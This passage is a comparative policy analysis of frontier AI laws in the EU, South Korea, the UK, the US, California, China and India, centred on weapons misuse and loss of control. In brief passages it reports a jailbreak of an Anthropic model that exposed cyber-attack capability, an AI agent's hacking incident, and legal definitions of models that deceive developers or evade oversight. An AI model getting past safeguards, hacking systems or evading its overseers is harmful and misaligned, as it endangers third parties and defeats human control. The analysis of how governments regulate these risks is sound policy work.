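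Regulators can't easily apply a definition like that, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Lawmakers reasoned in *Recital 111*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", for which computing power is only a stand-in.

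Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks

Article 55 doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. Those risks appear in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and in the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the work on its Safety and Security chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has the duties in Article 55 and must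 show in some other way that it meets them.

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. The first two of the four correspond to those in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and the third restores cyber attacks, which the ministers had left out.

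According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a company decides in advance what level of each risk is acceptable. It then analyses the model, compares the result with that level, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and repeats this until every risk is acceptable. It records its general method in a Framework and the results for each model in a Model Report. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

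The company still chooses the threshold, as it did under the voluntary commitments from Seoul, but a regulator can now object. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before then into compliance.

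In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus. They mostly concern high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Commission wanted to delay the rules for these systems, but it did not propose to change the 10^25 presumption or the duties in Article 55.

### Bletchley's sentence in Recital 110

The Bletchley governments warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same fourteen words appear in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, where EU lawmakers list the risks that "international approaches have so far identified". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen such an awkward phrase independently.

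The lawmakers wrote "approaches" in the plural, and they drew on more than one. Most of the rest of the list closely follows the code of conduct that the G7 adopted under its Hiroshima Process two days before the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 items include lower barriers to developing weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The EU takes part in the G7 and had also agreed to the Bletchley text, so its officials knew both documents.

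The timing fits. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023, a little over five weeks after Bletchley.

Copying the words into a recital raised their legal status only modestly. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. If a developer argued that loss of control was too speculative to count as a systemic risk, the Commission could cite Recital 110. Article 56 also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice, so the recital's list was a natural starting point for the Code.

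The EU text covers weapons risks more broadly than Seoul's. The ministers were concerned with models that help "non-state actors" get chemical or biological weapons. The recital is not limited to non-state actors, and it adds radiological and nuclear risks.

The shared phrase is good evidence that EU lawmakers read the Declaration, but much weaker evidence that it led them to regulate. The European Parliament had already asked for duties on foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, in June 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration*, a law firm's commentary, O'Keeffe (2023) suggested that the draft Act had influenced the summit, since both focused on such models and on risk-based policy. The EU may have helped put the subject on the summit's agenda and then borrowed the summit's wording.

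### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law is vague about the severe risks, which is a little surprising because the country co-hosted the summit at which ministers described them. The National Assembly passed the law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

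IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three separate sets of rules in the Act: transparency for generative AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. Under Article 32, which contains the frontier rules, the operator of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, have a risk management system for safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has carried out these measures. Article 32 does not name weapons or loss of control as risks operators must cover, though an operator that took the Seoul statement seriously would cover both.

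The decree sets the threshold. The law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), gives it as at least 10^26 total operations during the system's training. Some descriptions, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, present the figure as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of training.

South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold after about 29 days of training and South Korea's after about 290.

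Sources disagree about whether the final decree kept the draft's safety provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the version signed on 21 January 2026 as lacking them. That would matter a lot, because Article 32 applies to no one until the decree sets a threshold. But the entry is probably wrong. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported four weeks before the signing that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted and had rejected calls to suspend the obligations. On the day the law took effect, the Korea Herald's Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, listed safety obligations for high-performance AI among the law's three areas.

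Jie also reports that officials called these obligations a world first. That depends on whether one counts only countries, since the duties in the EU's Article 55 had applied since August 2025 and California's law since 1 January 2026.

AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and reports that the government will not impose fines until 22 January 2027. That amount is trivial for a frontier developer. The listed offences include refusing an inspection and ignoring a corrective order, but not poor risk management itself, so the ministry could apparently fine an operator for poor risk management only after the operator ignored an order to fix it. The ministry can also suspend a service that it considers a safety threat, which is a more serious sanction and is not subject to the grace period.

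### Testing without a statute in the United Kingdom

The UK convened the first summit and chose misuse and loss of control as its main subjects, but it did not legislate on either. On 9 November 2023, a week after the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, rejected calls for an AI law and said the government had no plans for a "copycat of EU legislation". O'Keeffe reports that Donelan considered existing regulators well placed to deal with AI in data privacy, competition, communications and financial services. None of those regulators is responsible for biological weapons or for a model that escapes its developer's control.

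Other laws cover part of the first risk. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 make it a crime to develop or produce such weapons, whether or not the offender used AI. They are aimed at the person who makes the weapon and don't require AI companies to test whether their models could help someone make one.

That work falls to the AI Security Institute. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the government tasked it in 2023 with testing advanced systems, carrying out safety research, and exchanging information with national and international bodies. The government wanted it ready in time for the models due for release in 2024. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and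 cyber attacks.

The institute tests models for both of the shared risks. In November 2024, for example, it published the results of a test that it and its American counterpart had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. The test covered the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to do software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked.

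Such a test happens only if the developer agrees to it. The institute was set up without a statute, so it has no legal power to demand a model, and it cannot delay a release over what it finds. A developer that expected a bad result could decline. But the institute's staff may see more this way than an inspector would, because a company that volunteers access can switch off safeguards or share unpublished details, and has less reason to involve its lawyers.

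After a change of government, UK ministers promised in July 2024 to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" AI models. They later spoke of making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and giving the institute more independence, but by the end of 2025 they had not introduced a bill to do so. The UK therefore had one of the world's most experienced public testing bodies but no rule on what should happen when a model failed its tests.

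### US federal measures in June 2026

The US government focused on a different danger, the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had striking abilities in this area. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

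Only cyber capability counts towards this threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it gave excellent advice on biological weapons or often deceived its overseers. The order therefore covers neither of the risks in the Seoul statement, and the cyber risk it does cover is not in that statement.

Agencies were to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for covered models by the beginning of August. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without authority from an existing statute or a new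 law from Congress.

NIST, whose AI institute belongs to the international testing network, is only one of the bodies agencies must consult on this work. The NSA makes the decision, based on secret tests. Other governments can't easily compare the results with their own, which makes it harder to build the shared understanding of risks that governments promised at Bletchley.

#### Export controls on Anthropic

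On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

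The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. They also allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

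It is much less clear that these rules cover someone who only uses a model over the internet. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government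 has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The restrictions were short-lived. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. The law firm adds that Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than challenge the order in court, so no judge ruled on whether the department had the power to issue it.

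Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered people defending computer networks in partner countries. This side effect was awkward for a government worried about cyber attacks.

#### A licensing system in practice

The export order changed how developers understood the voluntary framework. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need permission, citing this limited release and a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the president, but the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reached much the same conclusion, calling the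 export order "the mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's order had disclaimed.

Two leading developers did have to wait for the government in the same month, but this is closer to an informal veto than a licensing system. The government can use it when it wants to, whereas a licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. Developers here have none of those.

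The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about it, as the group explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, found it still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two pieces are not independent.) A restriction on sharing would particularly affect the UK, because British testing depends on American companies' willingness to provide their models.

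### California's SB 53

Both shared risks appear in American law, but at state level. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines the dangers more precisely than any other rule in the five jurisdictions.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

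- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Legislators thus attached a scale of harm to the capabilities that ministers had described in Seoul. They also excluded information that people can already get in a similar form from sources other than AI models. This exclusion put into law the idea of marginal risk, which Casado and others had pressed on governments.

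The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. All developers of these models must publish basic information at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

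California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. That gives legal force to promises that companies had made voluntarily in Seoul. A company with vague or generous thresholds is still less likely to violate its framework than one with strict thresholds. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can set weak thresholds without making such statements.

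#### An incident outside the law

By September 2026, there was a real case to compare with these definitions, a hack by OpenAI's AI. SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its narrow scope a mistake.

Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would therefore usually not have to be reported, even though regulators would want that kind of early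 warning.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded that month by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. In December, legislators introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

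New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). All of these state laws could be temporary. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says is meant to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state regulation. The order can't cancel state laws by itself, but Congress can override them. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

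### China's filing system and its safety framework

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. The requirements apply to models of any size, but the Measures exempt research and products that the public in China cannot use.

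In China's "filing" process, officials review the company's assessment and test the service themselves, so it is more than a notification. A provider that has not completed the process cannot properly launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China has turned registration into licensing and that the government has a veto over what AI products its citizens can use. The institute was arguing against pre-release vetting in the US, so it had a reason to put this strongly, but its basic description is fair.

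The security assessment mostly covers a service's output. The standard behind it lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services. A provider tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, some of which the model has to refuse. These could include a question about making a nerve agent. But testing refusals would not show how much the underlying model could help someone who got past the safeguards, or whether the model could evade human control.

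The main Chinese text on both of those dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and other bodies published on 15 September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that systems could escape human control. It recommends grading risks by how people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. China did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but Chinese officials have since published a similar list of dangers that also includes missiles.

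However, the Framework is guidance. It sets no threshold that developers must meet, and the CAC cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it. Chinese regulators often turn guidance into technical standards and later into binding rules, so the Framework may matter more than its non-binding status suggests.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law is binding. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendments on 28 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to support research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article does not require developers to test for weapons knowledge or loss of control, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for requiring such tests.

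### One model under all of these rules

To see how the rules differ, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Before release, it finds that the model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission, assess the danger and reduce it. The frontier rules in South Korea and California do not apply because training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The UK's institute can examine the model if the company agrees. The US federal framework applies only if the model is also good at hacking, though the Commerce Department might try another export order. In China, the company must complete the filing process if it launches a public service, and it would have to train the model to refuse dangerous questions.

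If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations, South Korea's and California's rules would apply too. South Korea would require it to manage the risk, and California would require it to publish a summary of its assessment. Neither they nor the EU set how much help a model can give before the company must hold it back, although the European Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

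The company might instead keep the larger model to itself and use it for AI research. This matters for loss of control because a model with access to its developer's own systems may have the best opportunity to evade oversight. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that intends to sell the model later still has to prepare, because the Code's signatories assess risks throughout a model's life. China's Measures do not apply. The US federal framework is open to models under development, but participation is voluntary.

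California is the exception, because SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. The Seoul ministers had left models used internally out of their role in setting up frameworks, so California went further than the 27 countries on this point.

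| | Main instrument | Trigger | Weapons misuse and loss of control | What developers must do | Enforcer and sanctions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Presumption above 10^25 training operations, or designation | Both in Recital 110 and the Code | Evaluate models, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; can order withdrawal | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
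| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | At least 10^26 training operations | Neither named; general duty to manage risks | Manage risks over the life cycle and report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT; fines up to 30 million won; can suspend a service | In force since January 2026; no fines until January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute; existing regulators | The developer's agreement | Institute tests for both; weapons laws apply to offenders | Nothing specific to frontier AI | No enforcer for frontier AI | Testing is voluntary; no frontier AI bill by the end of 2025 |
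| US, federal | Executive Order 14409; export controls | Classified cyber threshold; for export controls, a government letter | Neither is a trigger under the order | Nothing under the order; obey any export restriction | NSA sets the threshold; Commerce Department enforces export controls | Framework unpublished in October; controls on Anthropic lifted on 30 June |
| US, California | SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Both in the definition of catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework, publish assessments, report incidents | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; stricter rules in preparation |
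| China | Interim Measures; Framework 2.0; amended Cybersecurity Law | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Both in Framework 2.0, which is guidance | Pass a security assessment and file before launch | CAC; can stop a service | Measures in force since August 2023, amended law since January 2026 |

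## Why national approaches differ

The EU, South Korea, the UK, the US and China all accepted at Bletchley that misuse and loss of control could do catastrophic harm. Their rules therefore probably differ more because of each government's legal powers, public institutions, expertise and potential losses from a strict rule than because they disagree about the risks. There are too few countries to measure how much each cause matters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and warns that they are not a representative sample. Still, comparing governments that are alike in one respect and different in another can show which explanations are too simple.

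### Legal powers

The EU's treaties let it pass laws to stop differing national rules from dividing its single market. It has done this for decades with products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, whose makers must assess the dangers and meet common requirements before selling anywhere in the EU. *Patchwork vs Framework* (Bowen and Lölfing, 2026) traces the AI Act to this product-safety tradition, fundamental rights and market harmonisation. The tradition probably explains why the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant effect on the EU market. The treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act does not cover AI systems used only for that purpose.

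The UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration ends with a note under which references to governments also cover international organisations, but only within their legal powers. The EU therefore promised to build a risk-based policy only as far as its treaties allow.

A US federal agency needs authority from Congress before it can regulate anything, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so officials have had to use older laws. In June 2026, officials worried about a cyber weapon issued an export order against Anthropic that restricted users by nationality, probably because they were relying on export law, which deals with foreign access.

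US states can pass AI laws without approval from Congress, as long as federal law does not override them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures and 150 that became law.

The First Amendment also limits what US lawmakers can make companies disclose, although courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to state plain facts about its products. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that part of a California social media law was probably unconstitutional. The law required companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said forced them to take positions on controversial questions. American lawmakers therefore have a reason to ask AI companies for test results and incident reports rather than their opinions on how dangerous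 AI is. California's SB 53 mostly asks for facts, but the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments it requires involve some judgement, and a company could still challenge it.

Chinese regulators can require approval before a public launch, and courts are unlikely to stop them. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a study of the EU, US, UK and China, finds that China's centralised directives allow rapid, large-scale implementation but limit transparency and outside oversight.

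Differences in legal form can look like differences in philosophy. Nizza (2025) used software to compare the wording of the AI Act and recent US executive orders and found a "profound structural and conceptual divergence", with far more legal and procedural vocabulary in the AI Act. Some of that gap must come from the type of document. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it would contain fewer compliance terms than a statute even if both governments wanted the same outcome.

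A government's legal powers seem to explain what form its rules take much better than whether it makes any. The UK Parliament can pass almost any law, and the country followed EU product rules until the end of 2020, yet by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. California, whose powers are much narrower, passed a law.

### Testing bodies and regulators

To enforce a rule on frontier models, a government needs a public body that can judge whether a developer's safety assessment is sound. In the EU, the AI Office has the expertise and the mandate to supervise developers. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the Office and the EU's unified rule-making as institutional features that distinguish the EU from the US and China.

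The UK and India each have an institute that tests and advises, but leave enforcement to regulators for sectors such as finance and telecoms. This works reasonably well for a biased lending model, because a financial regulator is already responsible for lending, but badly for the two severe risks identified at Seoul, which belong to no sector. *Between Innovation and Oversight* likewise finds that the UK's approach allows agile responses but may cover some areas inconsistently.

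For a country's first frontier AI rules, institutions look more like a result of policy than a reason for it. The UK set up its testing institute in November 2023 but was not among the first to regulate. The EU agreed on a law in December 2023 and set up the AI Office the next year. South Korea opened its safety institute only a month before it passed its law, so the institute can hardly have caused it.

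The expertise of a government's agencies may influence which risks it regulates. The US federal threshold, for example, covers only cyber capabilities, the specialty of the agency that sets it. Even in this case, alarm about a model's hacking skills came first and probably led the administration to choose that agency.

### Hosting developers and competing with rivals

In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Private companies developed 91% of the total. A strict rule reduces sales, jobs and tax revenue in the countries where AI developers are based, and other countries do not face these losses. A host country therefore needs to think a danger is more likely before the rule is worthwhile, as in the break-even example.

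France, Germany and Italy help test whether hosting AI developers explains national positions, because EU member states share the same treaties and product-safety tradition. In November 2023, less than three weeks after agreeing the Bletchley Declaration, the three governments proposed letting foundation model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so hosting one can explain at most two of the three positions. The proposal failed, and the AI Act imposed binding duties on foundation model developers.

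Rivalry also makes delay less attractive. If a government expects a rival's companies to release an equally capable model within months, holding back its own companies loses them business and may lose the country a military advantage, without preventing the danger.

Researchers at the University of Turku attribute the conflict between the US federal government and the states partly to Silicon Valley's influence, and say the national AI policy framework closely matches what the major AI companies want. They also suggest that China protects its leading companies, for example by acting against counterfeit AI services that could be confused with DeepSeek's. But the match between US policy and the companies' wishes is weak evidence of lobbying, because an administration determined to stay ahead of China might have chosen much the same policy even if no company had asked for it.

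California doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation. It is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet its definitions of severe risk are the most precise in any of the rules compared above. Legislators limited the burden on companies by mainly requiring disclosure, and companies with thousands of specialised staff in the state can't easily leave.

The federal government doesn't fit this pattern either, since its export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Rivalry may explain the government's approach better than hosting does. Rivalry makes a general rule for American companies unattractive, but it gives the government a reason to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners.

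### Capacity and models that governments cannot inspect

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN trade and development figure that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The figure of 118 comes from a 2024 count of membership in seven initiatives outside the UN, including Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial statement, so it predates the Geneva Dialogue, to which more than 160 countries sent delegations. Attendance has improved since the count, but sending a delegation does not provide a country with people who can test AI models.

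Most rich countries are short of technical staff too, according to the panel. Ministers meeting in Seoul acknowledged their "different domestic capacities", according to the text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Kenya is better placed than most developing countries to act on the risks identified in international AI safety statements. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, belongs to the international testing network, and published a national AI strategy in March 2025. The network's joint tests found weak safeguards in Kiswahili, one of Kenya's official languages, so Kenya has evidence of a risk to its own people, but it has little leverage over developers. Banning a model until its developer improved the safeguards would deny Kenyans access to it, and the developer would lose only a small market.

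A state that cannot inspect a model still has several options:

- It can restrict where people use the model. Indian officials said in November 2026 that the government might tell critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).
- It can use models with downloadable weights, which keep sensitive data in the country and which the developer cannot switch off. However, anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use it.
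- It can build its own models, alone or with others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks this may take coalitions of countries, because of the data, money, computing power and energy required.
- It can build expertise through a national or regional safety institute, or by sending regulators to work in technical organisations.

India is also pursuing the third option. It has approved 12 start-ups to develop 20 models, and one official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not say how this was measured. Avoiding foreign models would protect government departments from suddenly losing access, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. It would not stop criminals from using foreign models against India.

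Governments can legislate on AI even when they lack capacity. Vietnam, which has no frontier developer, passed a general, risk-based AI law in December 2025, while the UK has no frontier AI law despite having one of the most experienced public testing bodies. Capacity matters more for whether a government can check what developers tell it.

### India's reasons and its change of position

India's IT ministry asked the committee behind the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) to give "a rationale for India's approach to AI governance based on local factors". The national-circumstances clause does not require this kind of explanation.

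The committee's reasons cover all four causes. It found that existing laws could deal with many AI risks. India had no single regulator for emerging technologies, so sector regulators would enforce the law and the new AI Safety Institute would advise them. The government mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy, and the committee advised that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". It also mentioned that regulatory capacity was limited, partly because officials often lack the technical knowledge to manage AI risks. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage and that regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

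The Press Information Bureau (2025), which publishes Indian government announcements, stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This overstates the Guidelines' effect, because the measures they add are largely voluntary and only existing laws could stop a deployment.

Some of the committee's concerns are specific to India. For example, it wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, since people could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing AI that reads medical scans. It also proposed a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, and a national database to which companies could report incidents without fear of penalties.

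This emphasis on observed harm probably affected how the committee treated the risks named in the Seoul statement, because a framework built on past harms tends to leave out disasters that have not happened yet. Loss of control is one of the committee's six risk categories, with remedies that include human review of critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers for high-speed trading. Chemical and biological weapons appear in none of the six, although India had agreed to the Seoul statement on them.

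The Indian government then changed its mind about needing an AI law. In December 2025, it told the upper house of parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage. By July 2026, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, was saying "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 23 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now justified a new law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

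India's AI law is still some way off. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a paper that would lay the foundation for the country's regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

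In those months, the Indian government's view of the danger changed, and so did American policy. India's legal powers, regulators and pool of experts cannot have changed much, so they do not explain the new position. In IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), Krishnan points out that the US had been the "loudest voice against AI regulation" and was now restricting access to some frontier models. Vaishnaw gave no reason for India's change, so Krishnan's remark is the best available evidence. It fits the idea that a rule puts a country at less of a disadvantage once its competitors have rules of their own.

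### Different rules or common rules

One argument for letting countries take different approaches is that each can fit its policies to local conditions. A law against prenatal sex selection matters more in India than in Norway, and an AI safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili. A single global rule would probably reflect the languages and concerns of the countries with the most AI experts.

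Another argument is that governments can learn from one another's experiments. In July 2026, Illinois became the only US state to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices. Other governments can copy the audits if they find problems that disclosure in California misses. If the audits are just expensive paperwork, the mistake is limited to one state. But governments learn little from such experiments unless someone measures the results, and the UN's experts found that governments rarely measure them.

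*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarises research by Perboli, Simionato and Pratali, who warn that a lack of coordination between countries risks normative fragmentation and regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit the differences between countries' rules. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes how a company might base itself in a permissive country and reach customers in a strict one through intermediaries.

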